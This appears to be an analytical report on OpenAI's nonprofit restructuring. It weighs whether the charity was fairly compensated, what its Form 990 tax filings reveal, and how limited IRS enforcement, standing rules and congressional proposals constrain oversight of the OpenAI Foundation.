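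But the $68 billion shortfall could also disappear. Schizer's total leaves out everyone who invested after 2023. If those investors put in $25 billion with a cap of three times their money, their claims alone would come to $75 billion. The test also treats a dollar of capped returns paid years from now as worth a dollar today. That is reasonable if the caps grow by 20% a year and investors demand a return of about 20% a year for the risk. If they would accept less, the capped claims were worth more than the test assumes, and the charity's claim was worth less. A single 20% increase in all the caps before the closing would have cut the minimum shortfall to about $13 billion.

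Microsoft's side of the deal also suggests that the charity received too little, and this evidence doesn't depend on the later investors. Microsoft ended up with shares worth about $25 billion more than its old cap, even after one annual increase in that cap. It gave up its cloud exclusivity and agreed not to use its veto, which may have been worth something, but it also gained access to AGI models. The charity held the uncapped claim, so Microsoft's gain most likely came from the charity.

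Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes the harshest estimate. Mowshowitz puts the charity's loss above $250 billion and thinks a case can be made for more than $500 billion. The lower figure would mean that the charity had owned at least $380 billion of a $500 billion company, leaving at most $120 billion for everyone else. That is possible if most of OpenAI's value comes from the chance of extreme success. The higher figure exceeds the whole company's value in October 2025, so it could be right only at a higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion that Mowshowitz mentions for a future listing.

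According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz also argues that control alone would justify giving the charity 20% to 40% of the company. But the charity sold only part of its control, so it was not owed the full premium for control. Mowshowitz is fairly positive about the control rights it kept, and thinks they could matter more than the money if OpenAI respects them.

### Why the charity may still have gained

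OpenAI's main argument is that the restructuring gives the nonprofit money sooner. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it would have waited until the capped holders had received $275 billion or more. Obsolete reports that the company expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. If AI turns out to be dangerous, money for safety research in 2026 could do far more good than a larger sum in 2040. Not For Private Gain accepts that earlier spending is a benefit, though it still considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

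The old claim could also have been worth very little. If OpenAI paid out only $300 billion, the charity would have received at most $25 billion, compared with $78 billion under the new structure. The new shares are risky because they are all in one company that loses money, but the Foundation can sell some of them and buy safer assets. It would have struggled to sell the old claim, which was on profits above undisclosed caps.

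These are good reasons for a charity to want the exchange, but they do not justify a low price. A charity may sensibly prefer $130 billion to a small chance of trillions, but fair market value depends on what a buyer would pay for that chance, and the other investors in the exchange seem to have wanted it badly.

A better defense of the price is that the caps limited the company's growth. TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026) reports Coates's testimony that 30% of a $200 billion company is better than a much larger share of a much smaller one. Coates was discussing outside investment in general, but the point also applies to the caps, since some of OpenAI's funding depended on the restructuring. If the company would have been worth less than about $432 billion with the caps in place, there was no $68 billion shortfall.

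Mowshowitz replies that new investors could have received uncapped shares while existing investors kept their caps. That would have protected more of the charity's claim, but Microsoft could have blocked it. Mowshowitz also doubts that investors who had bought in at valuations below $200 billion would have demanded their money back from a company worth $500 billion. That seems right for the earlier investors, though less so for SoftBank, which had committed its money at a higher price.

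Based on the public figures, the charity seems more likely than not to have been underpaid. The margin is small enough that the later investors' undisclosed caps could reverse that judgment.

### The missing documents

The most important document is the partnership agreement in force just before the exchange, including every holder's cap, the rate at which the cap grew, and the order of payment. The valuations prepared by the board's advisers and by Moelis would show what they thought the old rights were worth and whether they put a price on the control that the nonprofit gave up. Not For Private Gain sensibly suggests checking these valuations by using the financial projections that OpenAI showed its investors to compare the expected value of the old rights with that of the new shares and warrant.

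The warrant's formula is also secret. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) notes that investors cannot model their dilution without knowing how many shares the warrant covers. A public offering should reveal that number, because buyers will need to know what the Foundation can claim. The prospectus is less likely to include the 2025 valuations.

The IRS could demand those valuations in an examination. If they show that the nonprofit's old profit rights and the control it gave up were worth well over $157 billion, the charity sold for too little, no matter how much its shares have risen since.

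## What Form 990 filings reveal

Federal law requires a charity to show the public its annual returns, filed on Form 990, and its application for exemption. OpenAI's business is still private, and outsiders cannot demand its valuations or partnership agreements, so its Form 990s are among the few accounts it regularly has to publish.

### What a charity must report

| Part of the return | What the charity reports | OpenAI's entry for 2024 |
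|---|---|---|
| Part III | Its mission and largest programs | $7.7 million of program spending, nearly all of it grants |
| Part VI | Governance, conflict policies and changes to its founding documents | One change, the new name |
| Part VII and Schedule J | Pay, including pay from related companies | 12 people, paid almost entirely by the companies |
| Schedule A | The gifts and income that make it a public charity | Five years of figures |
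| Schedule L | Loans, grants and business deals with insiders | Not required, because OpenAI reported none |
| Schedule O | Explanations in words | Reasons for several answers, including one on joint ventures |
| Schedule R | Related companies and dealings with them | 13 companies |

Most Form 990 questions about governance and insiders take a yes or no, and the answers can mislead when read without the explanations in Schedule O. For both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered yes when asked whether it had followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures, but it explained in Schedule O that it had no written policy and had taken other steps to protect its exemption.

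### OpenAI's accounts from 2021 to 2024

The figures for the first two years in this table come from OpenAI's 2022 return, and the others come from its 2023 and 2024 returns. The last column covers only what the nonprofit itself spent on pay and benefits.

| Year | Revenue | Assets at year end | Grants | Nonprofit's own payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $11,728 | $19,976,363 | $75,000 | $327,614 |
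| 2022 | $44,485 | $18,795,584 | $363,333 | $129,205 |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $22,678,253 | $2,641,712 | None |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $14,665,036 | $7,610,333 | $14,076 |

The nonprofit spent $7.1 million more than it received in 2024 and finished the year with net assets of $14 million. At that rate, those assets would last about two years. This supports OpenAI's argument that the charity needed resources sooner than the old profit rights could supply them.

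The payroll column is small because the companies paid nearly everyone. Including those payments, the people OpenAI had to list received $808,677 in 2023 and $1,564,606 in 2024, before benefits. The increase came from fees for outside directors, which rose from nothing to $971,226. Altman's reported pay rose slightly, from $64,957 to $65,638. Emmett Shear, chief executive for ten days in November 2023, received $3,720.

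OpenAI also had to estimate how many hours each person worked. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee, and its directors and officers together worked about 55 hours a week. That is little time to supervise one of the world's most valuable private companies. Directors of large companies also work part-time, but they can usually rely on a staff that answers to them.

### The change of mission wording

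Every return includes a short statement of the charity's mission. Aprill and colleagues quote the statements for 2016 and 2021, and the later ones are in the returns.

| Return | What OpenAI said it aimed to do | "Safely" | Financial clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole" | No | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | No | Yes |
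| 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | No | No |

The financial clause described the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 statement also left out the previous year's goal that AI's benefits should be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

A critic could read the new wording as a sign that OpenAI stopped promising safety and freedom from financial pressure once it could no longer keep that promise. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, 20 days after the restructuring removed the profit caps. The return covered a year in which the caps still applied, but on this reading OpenAI wrote its mission statement for a company that now had ordinary shareholders.

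The innocent explanation is that OpenAI replaced an old mission statement with its official one. Its amended articles had used much the same words as the new statement since at least April 2020. The word "safely" was also a recent addition that did not appear in 2016 or 2021. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, OpenAI still wrote of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity".

OpenAI's charity gave more to safety in 2024, when its mission statement omitted "safely", than in 2023, when the statement included it. This supports the innocent reading of the omission. In 2023, the only American grant that OpenAI labeled as safety research was $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, about 13% of the year's total giving. In 2024, about $6.3 million of the $7.6 million went to safety, mostly for university research under the name "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems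 more capable than people. OpenAI had disbanded its own superalignment team in May 2024, so the grants don't prove that safety became a higher priority inside the company.

OpenAI's deletion of the financial clause is harder to explain as an attempt to match its articles, because it could have done that years earlier. The clause was there in 2016 and remained in 2023, after Microsoft had invested $13 billion. The timing suggests that the restructuring prompted the change, perhaps because a lawyer noticed that the clause no longer described the business. The deletion has little legal effect in itself, because the charity's purposes come from its certificate of incorporation, not from a summary on a tax form.

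### What outsiders can infer from Schedule R

OpenAI has never published the nonprofit's percentage interest in the old companies. Aprill and colleagues inferred an upper limit of 50% from a single answer in Schedule R of the 2021 return, where the nonprofit reported that OpenAI LLC was not a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13).

The inference is sound if OpenAI answered correctly. It also applies to more than one company, because OpenAI reported no controlled entities for either 2023 or 2024. A partnership counts as controlled if the organization holds an interest in more than half of its profits or capital. The nonprofit was entitled to all the profits above the caps, so OpenAI must have decided that this right did not amount to more than half of the profits at the time. It is unclear how to measure a right that pays nothing until everyone else has reached a cap, so the answer is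 weak evidence of what the right was worth in 2025.

Schedule R also complicates the argument that OpenAI's business was legally separate from the charity. Aprill and colleagues described the company in which Microsoft had its stake as a corporation for tax purposes. OpenAI LLC was still a corporation in 2024, but by 2023 there was also OpenAI Global LLC, which OpenAI listed as a partnership. OpenAI's structure chart at the time showed Microsoft as a minority owner of OpenAI Global.

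The lines in this diagram of the 2024 entries show direct control, not ownership.

```
OpenAI's nonprofit
   |
OpenAI GP LLC ................. no separate tax existence
   |
   +-- OpenAI Holdings LLC .... partnership
   |      |
   |      +-- OAI Corporation . corporation
   |
   +-- OpenAI Global LLC ...... partnership
   |
   +-- Aestas LLC ............. partnership
   |
   +-- OpenAI LLC ............. corporation
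          |
          +-- seven subsidiaries, mostly foreign
```

A partnership's acts generally count as its partners' acts. OpenAI reported that it was a "general or managing partner" of OpenAI Global through the management company that the nonprofit wholly owned. If the management company also had a share of the profits or capital, the IRS could treat OpenAI Global's business as the nonprofit's own and apply the joint venture rulings to the events of November 2023.

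OpenAI would probably answer that the management company only managed the partnership. The nonprofit may have held its financial interest through OAI Corporation, in which case the partnership's acts would not have counted as the charity's. That would fit OpenAI's explanation in Schedule O that the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through" to the nonprofit. The ownership percentages could settle this, but OpenAI left those columns blank. It explained that it had received no share of income or loss, which accounts for the blank income column but not the missing ownership percentages.

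OpenAI's account of its programs is also awkward for that defense. In Part III, it listed the video model Sora and free access to o1-mini among the milestones it reached in 2024 "through its control" of the for-profit companies. A charity can fairly say that a company it controls advances its mission, and saying so doesn't make the company's acts its own. But an IRS examiner arguing that the business was an arm of the charity would probably quote that passage.

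Schedule R can also raise questions about money. For 2023, OpenAI reported leasing facilities, equipment or other assets worth $2.4 million to OpenAI Global but reported no rental revenue. The nonprofit may have held an office lease and passed the cost on to the company, which would be harmless. But if the company used the nonprofit's property without paying, it received a subsidy.

### The 2025 return

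The New York Times obtained the return for 2025 and reported on it on 1 December 2026. According to the extract on Slashdot, the return lists year-end values of $140.2 billion for the Foundation's shares and $26.8 billion for its rights to more shares. If the shares were still 26% of the company, OpenAI was worth about $539 billion, somewhat more than the $500 billion implied in October.

At the end of 2024, the charity reported $14.7 million in assets, including $14.1 million in cash, and no investments in securities. Its right to all of OpenAI's profits above the caps therefore appeared at little or no value, although investors had recently valued the company at $157 billion. As a result, comparing only the balance sheets makes the charity look as if it became more than 11,000 times richer in a year, and the old returns don't help in judging whether it received a fair price.

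The 2025 return could be much more useful for that purpose. A charity that exchanges more than 25% of its net assets must complete Schedule N, reporting the fair market value of what it gave up and how it determined that value. The nonprofit's old profit rights were almost certainly worth more than a quarter of its net assets at market value. Press figures describe what the Foundation held after the exchange, but a completed Schedule N would give OpenAI's own valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

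### Why the returns are incomplete

The information arrives late. OpenAI signed its 2023 return in November 2024 and its 2024 return on the last day allowed after an extension. A deal made in January 2024 could therefore have stayed out of public view for more than 22 months.

The returns are also self-reported. An outside accounting firm prepares the forms, an audit committee of independent directors reviews them, and Altman signs them under penalty of perjury, but nobody has to audit the answers. For 2023, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit was included in independently audited accounts for the whole group. For 2024, it reported no audit, only a lighter check by an accountant, and gave no reason for the change. The returns can also contain small errors. The 2023 return dates Altman's removal to 19 November, two days after OpenAI announced it, and does not list Mira Murati, who was interim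 chief executive in between.

The largest gap in the filings is information about the business. A charity must name its taxable subsidiaries but doesn't have to attach their accounts, so OpenAI's returns contain no sales figures for ChatGPT, no computing costs and no contracts with Microsoft. A public charity may also remove donors' names from the public copy, although a private foundation must publish them. Readers therefore cannot tell who gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2023, even though the source of that money matters for its status as a public charity.

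### The most useful additions

| Dispute | What OpenAI has reported | What would help decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the 2025 exchange was fair | The value of the new shares and rights | The value of the old rights, with the appraisal |
| Whether founders received too much equity | Three people held profits interests | Their names, grant dates and amounts |
| Whether the company's acts were the charity's | The tax status of each company | Who owned each partnership, and in what proportions |
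| Whether directors' companies got special terms | No deals with the nonprofit | Their deals with the operating company |

The form already has a place for most of this information. Charities are supposed to name the people in an equity plan and give the amounts on Schedule J, but in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI gave only the number of participants. It noted that the interests had a liquidation value of zero when granted. That may be why it listed no amounts, but it does not explain the missing names. The IRS could ask OpenAI to complete these entries and the blank ownership columns in Schedule R without a change in the law.

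Requiring disclosure of directors' dealings with the operating company would take a new rule. The IRS could extend Schedule L to every company whose board a charity can appoint, so that OpenAI would have to report its contracts with Sierra, Quora and Helion each year. A public offering would bring some of the same disclosure, but securities rules are meant to protect investors, and a contract too small to matter to investors can still improperly benefit a charity's director.

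## How often the IRS enforces the rules

OpenAI's disclosures on its returns have little effect unless someone at the IRS acts on them. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, the agency examined 889 returns in the main Form 990 series, according to the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million information returns that year, so the agency examined roughly one in 1,700.

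### Examinations and revocations

The table combines IRS figures with figures from *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS.

| Measure | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Section 501(c)(3) organizations on file | 1,596,231 |
| Main Form 990 series returns examined | 889 |
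| Private foundation and similar returns examined | 77 |
| Unrelated business income tax returns examined | 77, of about 182,000 filed |
| Penalty tax returns (Form 4720) examined | 188 |
| Exemptions revoked after an examination | 44 |
| Exemptions revoked automatically | 56,932 |

An organization automatically loses its exemption if it fails to file for three years in a row. Many that lose it this way have probably stopped operating, so automatic revocations are not evidence of active enforcement. The 44 revocations after an examination are the total for exempt organizations of every kind, of which there are about 1.9 million.

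The IRS also rejects very few applicants. In the same year, it approved 121,913 applications and related requests under section 501(c)(3) and rejected 117. Applicants withdrew or failed to complete most of the rest. The IRS therefore has to find most violations after it has granted an exemption.

Examinations used to be more common. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS had examined about 0.7% of exempt organizations' returns in 2013. By 2023 the rate was about 0.16%, based on the 2,464 examined filings reported in Nonprofit Law Blog's *IRS TE/GE FY 2023 Accomplishments Letter*. That count includes related employment and excise tax returns. About 76% of the examinations closed in 2023 led to some change, but the IRS tries to pick returns that look wrong, so that percentage can't be applied to charities as a whole.

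Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) reports that the 889 examinations in 2025 were about a third more than the year before. The law firm links the rise to the Trump administration's hostility to some exempt organizations. TIGTA attributes it to new staff, which fits the timing better, since the hiring began under the previous administration and an examination can take more than a year. The firm's percentages imply that the IRS examined about 2,700 such returns in 2016, three times as many as in 2025.

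The OpenAI Foundation must be more likely to be examined than the average exempt organization, because most are tiny and it is the richest charity in the country. The IRS publishes no examination rate for large charities, but it does for large companies. By September 2025 it had examined, or was examining, 29% of the 2022 tax returns from corporations with at least $20 billion in assets. OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation controls, probably has that much in assets by now, so it may be more likely to be audited than the Foundation. But an audit of the company would check how much tax it owed, not whether the Foundation was serving the public.

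Nobody outside the government can tell how often the IRS uses the section 4958 tax on excess benefits. Insiders and managers owe that tax personally, and the IRS says data on individuals' taxes are not available. For organizations, the IRS's *Excise Taxes, Calendar Year 2024* (2026) counts $733.6 million in reported penalty and similar taxes, including $539.5 million from the tax on pay above $1 million.

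### Staff before and after the cuts of 2025

The IRS division that oversees charities also handles pension plans, governments and tax-exempt bonds. It grew quickly after Congress gave the IRS extra money in 2022, according to figures from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

| Fiscal year | Whole division | Exempt organizations staff | Revocations after examination |
|---|---|---|---|
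| 2021 | 1,558 | 550 | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,537 | 541 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,436 | 496 | 141 |
| 2024 | 1,733 | 646 | 87 |
| 2025 | 2,171 | 868 | 44 |

The 2025 figures still include 723 people, about a third of the division's workforce, who accepted offers to leave. Without them, the division has roughly 1,450 employees, about as many as in 2023. TIGTA does not say how many of the 723 worked on exempt organizations.

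The IRS revoked the most exemptions in the year it had the fewest employees. Adding staff did not increase revocations, at least in the short run, partly because experienced agents spent time training new ones. The cuts may therefore weaken enforcement gradually, by removing people who had just learned the work.

The division has also cut back its compliance checks, in which staff ask about particular entries on a return without opening an examination. It completed 13,349 checks in 2021 and 4,622 in 2025, and it planned to have four employees handle the unfinished ones. Its priorities for 2026 include payments to college athletes for the use of their names and images, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

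### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can report a charity to the IRS on Form 13909 and attach evidence. The IRS reviews complaints in several stages, and most complaints probably end at the first.

```
Complaint on Form 13909
        |
        v
IRS staff review it ---------> no examination
        |
        v
Examination -----------------> no change, advice, tax,
        |                      or a negotiated agreement
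        v
Proposed revocation
        |
        v
IRS appeals office ----------> settlement
        |
        v
Final revocation
        |
        v
Court, if the charity sues
```

The reviewers decide whether the complaint describes a likely violation. If they refer it for examination, an agent asks the charity for records and interviews its officers. A charity facing revocation normally has 30 days to protest to the appeals office. If it loses there, it has 90 days to ask a court to restore its exemption. Meanwhile, an individual donor can still deduct gifts of up to $1,000. An insider who owes a penalty tax can go to the Tax Court before paying, as the Caracci family did. Their case ended more than ten years after the transfer that caused it.

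Someone who complains to the IRS usually hears nothing after an acknowledgment letter. Section 6103 of the tax code forbids IRS staff to disclose information about a taxpayer, including whether an examination is under way. Congress tightened this rule in 1976, after the Nixon White House had sought tax information about its opponents.

Some information about enforcement does reach outsiders. The IRS publishes the names of organizations that lose their exemption, so that donors know. It may also tell state charity officials, if they ask, that it proposes to revoke an organization's exemption. A charity can disclose its own examination, as Mozilla did. Since 2019, the IRS has had to tell any whistleblower who claims a reward that it has referred the case for examination, and again when the taxpayer pays.

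The Midas Project's July 2025 complaint has had no publicly reported outcome. A complaint doesn't oblige the IRS to act, although TipRanks wrote at the time that OpenAI was in "the crosshairs of U.S. tax enforcement". The agency may have closed the case without an examination, or it may be examining OpenAI now. Some 17 months without a reported outcome is weak evidence either way, because the IRS still has time to act. Under the usual three-year limit, it can challenge transactions reported for 2024 until November 2028, and those in the 2025 restructuring for about a year longer.

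### Why nobody else can sue

If the IRS does nothing, outsiders can rarely ask a federal court to make it act. They must have standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy.

In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), low-income patients challenged an IRS ruling that let hospitals keep their exemption while giving less free care. Hospitals had turned some of them away. The Supreme Court held that the patients had no standing, because a hospital threatened with losing its exemption might give it up rather than treat them.

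*Allen v. Wright* (1984) applied similar reasoning to a case about racial discrimination. Parents of Black children in public schools argued that the IRS was too lenient with private schools that excluded Black students. The Court thought it was speculative whether any of those schools would change its policy to keep its tax exemption, or whether enough would do so to help integrate the public schools.

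The two decisions would make a suit over OpenAI's exemption very difficult. A person who fears unsafe AI would have to show that taxing the Foundation would make OpenAI's models safer. A donor would have to explain how taxing the charity would remedy the misuse of a gift. Competitors have sometimes had more success in other areas of law, but in 1977 an appeals court refused to let travel agents challenge the tax treatment of charities that sold tours. OpenAI's rivals would have an even weaker claim, because the business they compete with already pays corporate tax.

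A charity can sue if the IRS revokes its exemption, so courts can correct the agency for being too strict. They almost never get to decide whether it has been too lenient. If the IRS wrongly accepts OpenAI's structure, a federal tax case is unlikely to reveal the mistake, though the state attorneys general can still sue under state charity law.

### What revocation would do to the mission

If the IRS concluded that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose and revoked the Foundation's exemption, the Foundation would owe tax when it sold shares. It might then have to sell up to $1.27 billion of stock to make $1 billion in grants. The company would keep operating as before. Revocation would not restore the profit caps, replace a director or recover money from anyone who had gained too much.

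Revoking the charity's tax exemption would also free it from the federal rules it had broken. A taxable nonprofit does not have to file Form 990 or obey section 501(c)(3)'s ban on private inurement. Section 4958 would still cover the charity for a few years because of the five-year look-back, but the IRS would give up most of its influence over the charity's behavior.

Threatening to revoke a charity's exemption can be much more useful than revoking it. In 1999, the IRS told the Bishop Estate, a very wealthy Hawaiian charity that runs the Kamehameha Schools, that it would lose its exemption unless its five trustees left. Each had been receiving roughly $1 million a year, which the trustees had been paying themselves. A state judge removed four of them and accepted the fifth's resignation, and the estate kept its exemption under an agreement with the IRS.

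The IRS could try something similar with OpenAI, for example by asking for more independent directors and a staff for the safety committee. But the Bishop Estate case involved obvious self-enrichment, and a state court was already considering whether to remove the trustees. Mission drift is harder to prove, and the IRS has no special expertise in judging whether an AI lab is careful enough.

### Deterrence without audits

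The best argument for discounting these low numbers is that charities obey the law for reasons other than the risk of an audit. Treasury rules forbid tax advisers to base their advice on the chance that the IRS will not notice. Accountants must assume that the IRS will examine a doubtful tax position with full knowledge of the facts. Mozilla, for example, set up its reserve for tax on search income well before the IRS began its examination.

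The IRS examined about 220 more returns in 2025 than in 2024, out of 1.5 million, and Fox Rothschild's post urged exempt organizations in general to prepare for an audit.

Even a small risk of losing its exemption would be reason enough for the Foundation to pay for careful legal advice. If the chance were one in a thousand, and the loss would cost the Foundation $35 billion in tax, the expected cost would be $35 million, which is much more than the advice would cost.

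OpenAI's 2019 design is good evidence that lawyers took the rules seriously, even though the IRS examined very few charities. Aprill and colleagues describe the nonprofit as having put on "the belt and suspenders". OpenAI LLC's choice to be taxed as a corporation and the ban on activities that would endanger the exemption make sense only as responses to tax law, so they are strong evidence that the law led OpenAI to protect its exemption. The design is weaker evidence that the law led OpenAI to protect its mission, because the founders might have put the mission ahead of profit anyway.

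This kind of deterrence also mainly affects what documents say. A lawyer who insists on a clause about control cannot make directors stand up to investors four years later. Outside professionals also do not check everything. OpenAI, for example, reported no independent audit of the nonprofit's accounts for 2024. Clients will also take advisers' warnings less seriously if they come to believe that the IRS never enforces the rules.

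### The risk of political enforcement

A stronger IRS could also do more harm if a president used it against opponents. In April 2025, after Harvard rejected his administration's demands about how the university was run, President Trump suggested that it should lose its tax exemption. On 2 May he wrote that the government was "going to be taking away" the exemption. Harvard is a section 501(c)(3) organization, like the OpenAI Foundation, so a precedent set against Harvard could also apply to the foundation.

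Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the inspector general. The penalty is up to five years in prison. No court has decided whether a public statement like the one about Harvard counts as a request.

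Political interference in IRS enforcement could harm an AI lab or protect it. In early 2025, Elon Musk was advising the president while suing OpenAI and bidding for its nonprofit's assets. The law would have barred him from asking for an audit of OpenAI, and no public evidence suggests that he did. A lab on good terms with the White House might instead hope that the IRS would leave it alone. Outsiders would struggle to detect either kind of interference because of taxpayer secrecy.

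This is a reason to want clear rules and career staff choosing the cases, but it is a poor argument for not enforcing the law at all, because an agency that rarely examines large charities looks more political when it does examine one.

### Proposals in Congress

The 2026 debate over AI wealth has been mostly about founders' gifts. According to UCLA Law, members of Congress worry about the tax the government loses when founders of Anthropic and OpenAI donate stock. A founder who gave away $1 billion of shares that had cost almost nothing could avoid about $238 million in tax on the gain and, with enough other income, save up to about $350 million more through the deduction. Limiting these tax benefits would not make the IRS supervise a hybrid AI lab any more closely.

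The bills that have advanced deal with other matters. On 22 July 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee approved four bills, EY reported. They cover charities that sponsor other groups' projects, the treatment of religious organizations, foreign gifts to political committees, and foreign gifts to exempt organizations. In February, Representative David Schweikert suggested a bipartisan redesign of Form 990, which attracted some Democratic interest, according to EY. This could matter more to OpenAI, because a new form could require charities to report deals between their directors and companies the charities control.

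Congress has also considered tougher penalties. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2017 Senate proposal to tax the charity itself at 10% of an excess benefit, unless the charity had taken reasonable care. Like revocation, this tax would have the flaw of taking money from the organization that had lost out. The proposal would also have stopped managers from using professional advice as a complete defense. That change seems more promising for OpenAI, whose directors can easily afford favorable opinions. The only current bill on section 4958 that the researchers found concerns drug and medical device organizations.

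A bill from Senator Sanders's office instead proposes a public AI wealth fund and an excise tax. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds of some kind. A tax set by Congress would give the public a share of AI profits without relying on a charity's directors to protect that share, but it would not give anyone the Foundation's power to stop an unsafe release.

### What the IRS could publish

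The IRS could publish examination rates for charities by size, as it does for corporations. Readers could then judge how strongly OpenAI's continued exemption suggests compliance. The exemption would be meaningful evidence if the IRS examined a third of the largest charities, but almost none if it examined one in a thousand. Without naming anyone, the agency could also report how many complaints lead to examinations and how much section 4958 tax it assesses.

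The chairs of the congressional tax committees can already ask the IRS for OpenAI's confidential tax information, although they could not freely make it public. OpenAI could itself say whether the Foundation is under examination. The legal advice and early drafts from 2019 would be the best test of whether tax law had a deterrent effect. If investors asked for weaker protections and OpenAI's lawyers refused because of the exemption, tax law protected the mission without an audit.
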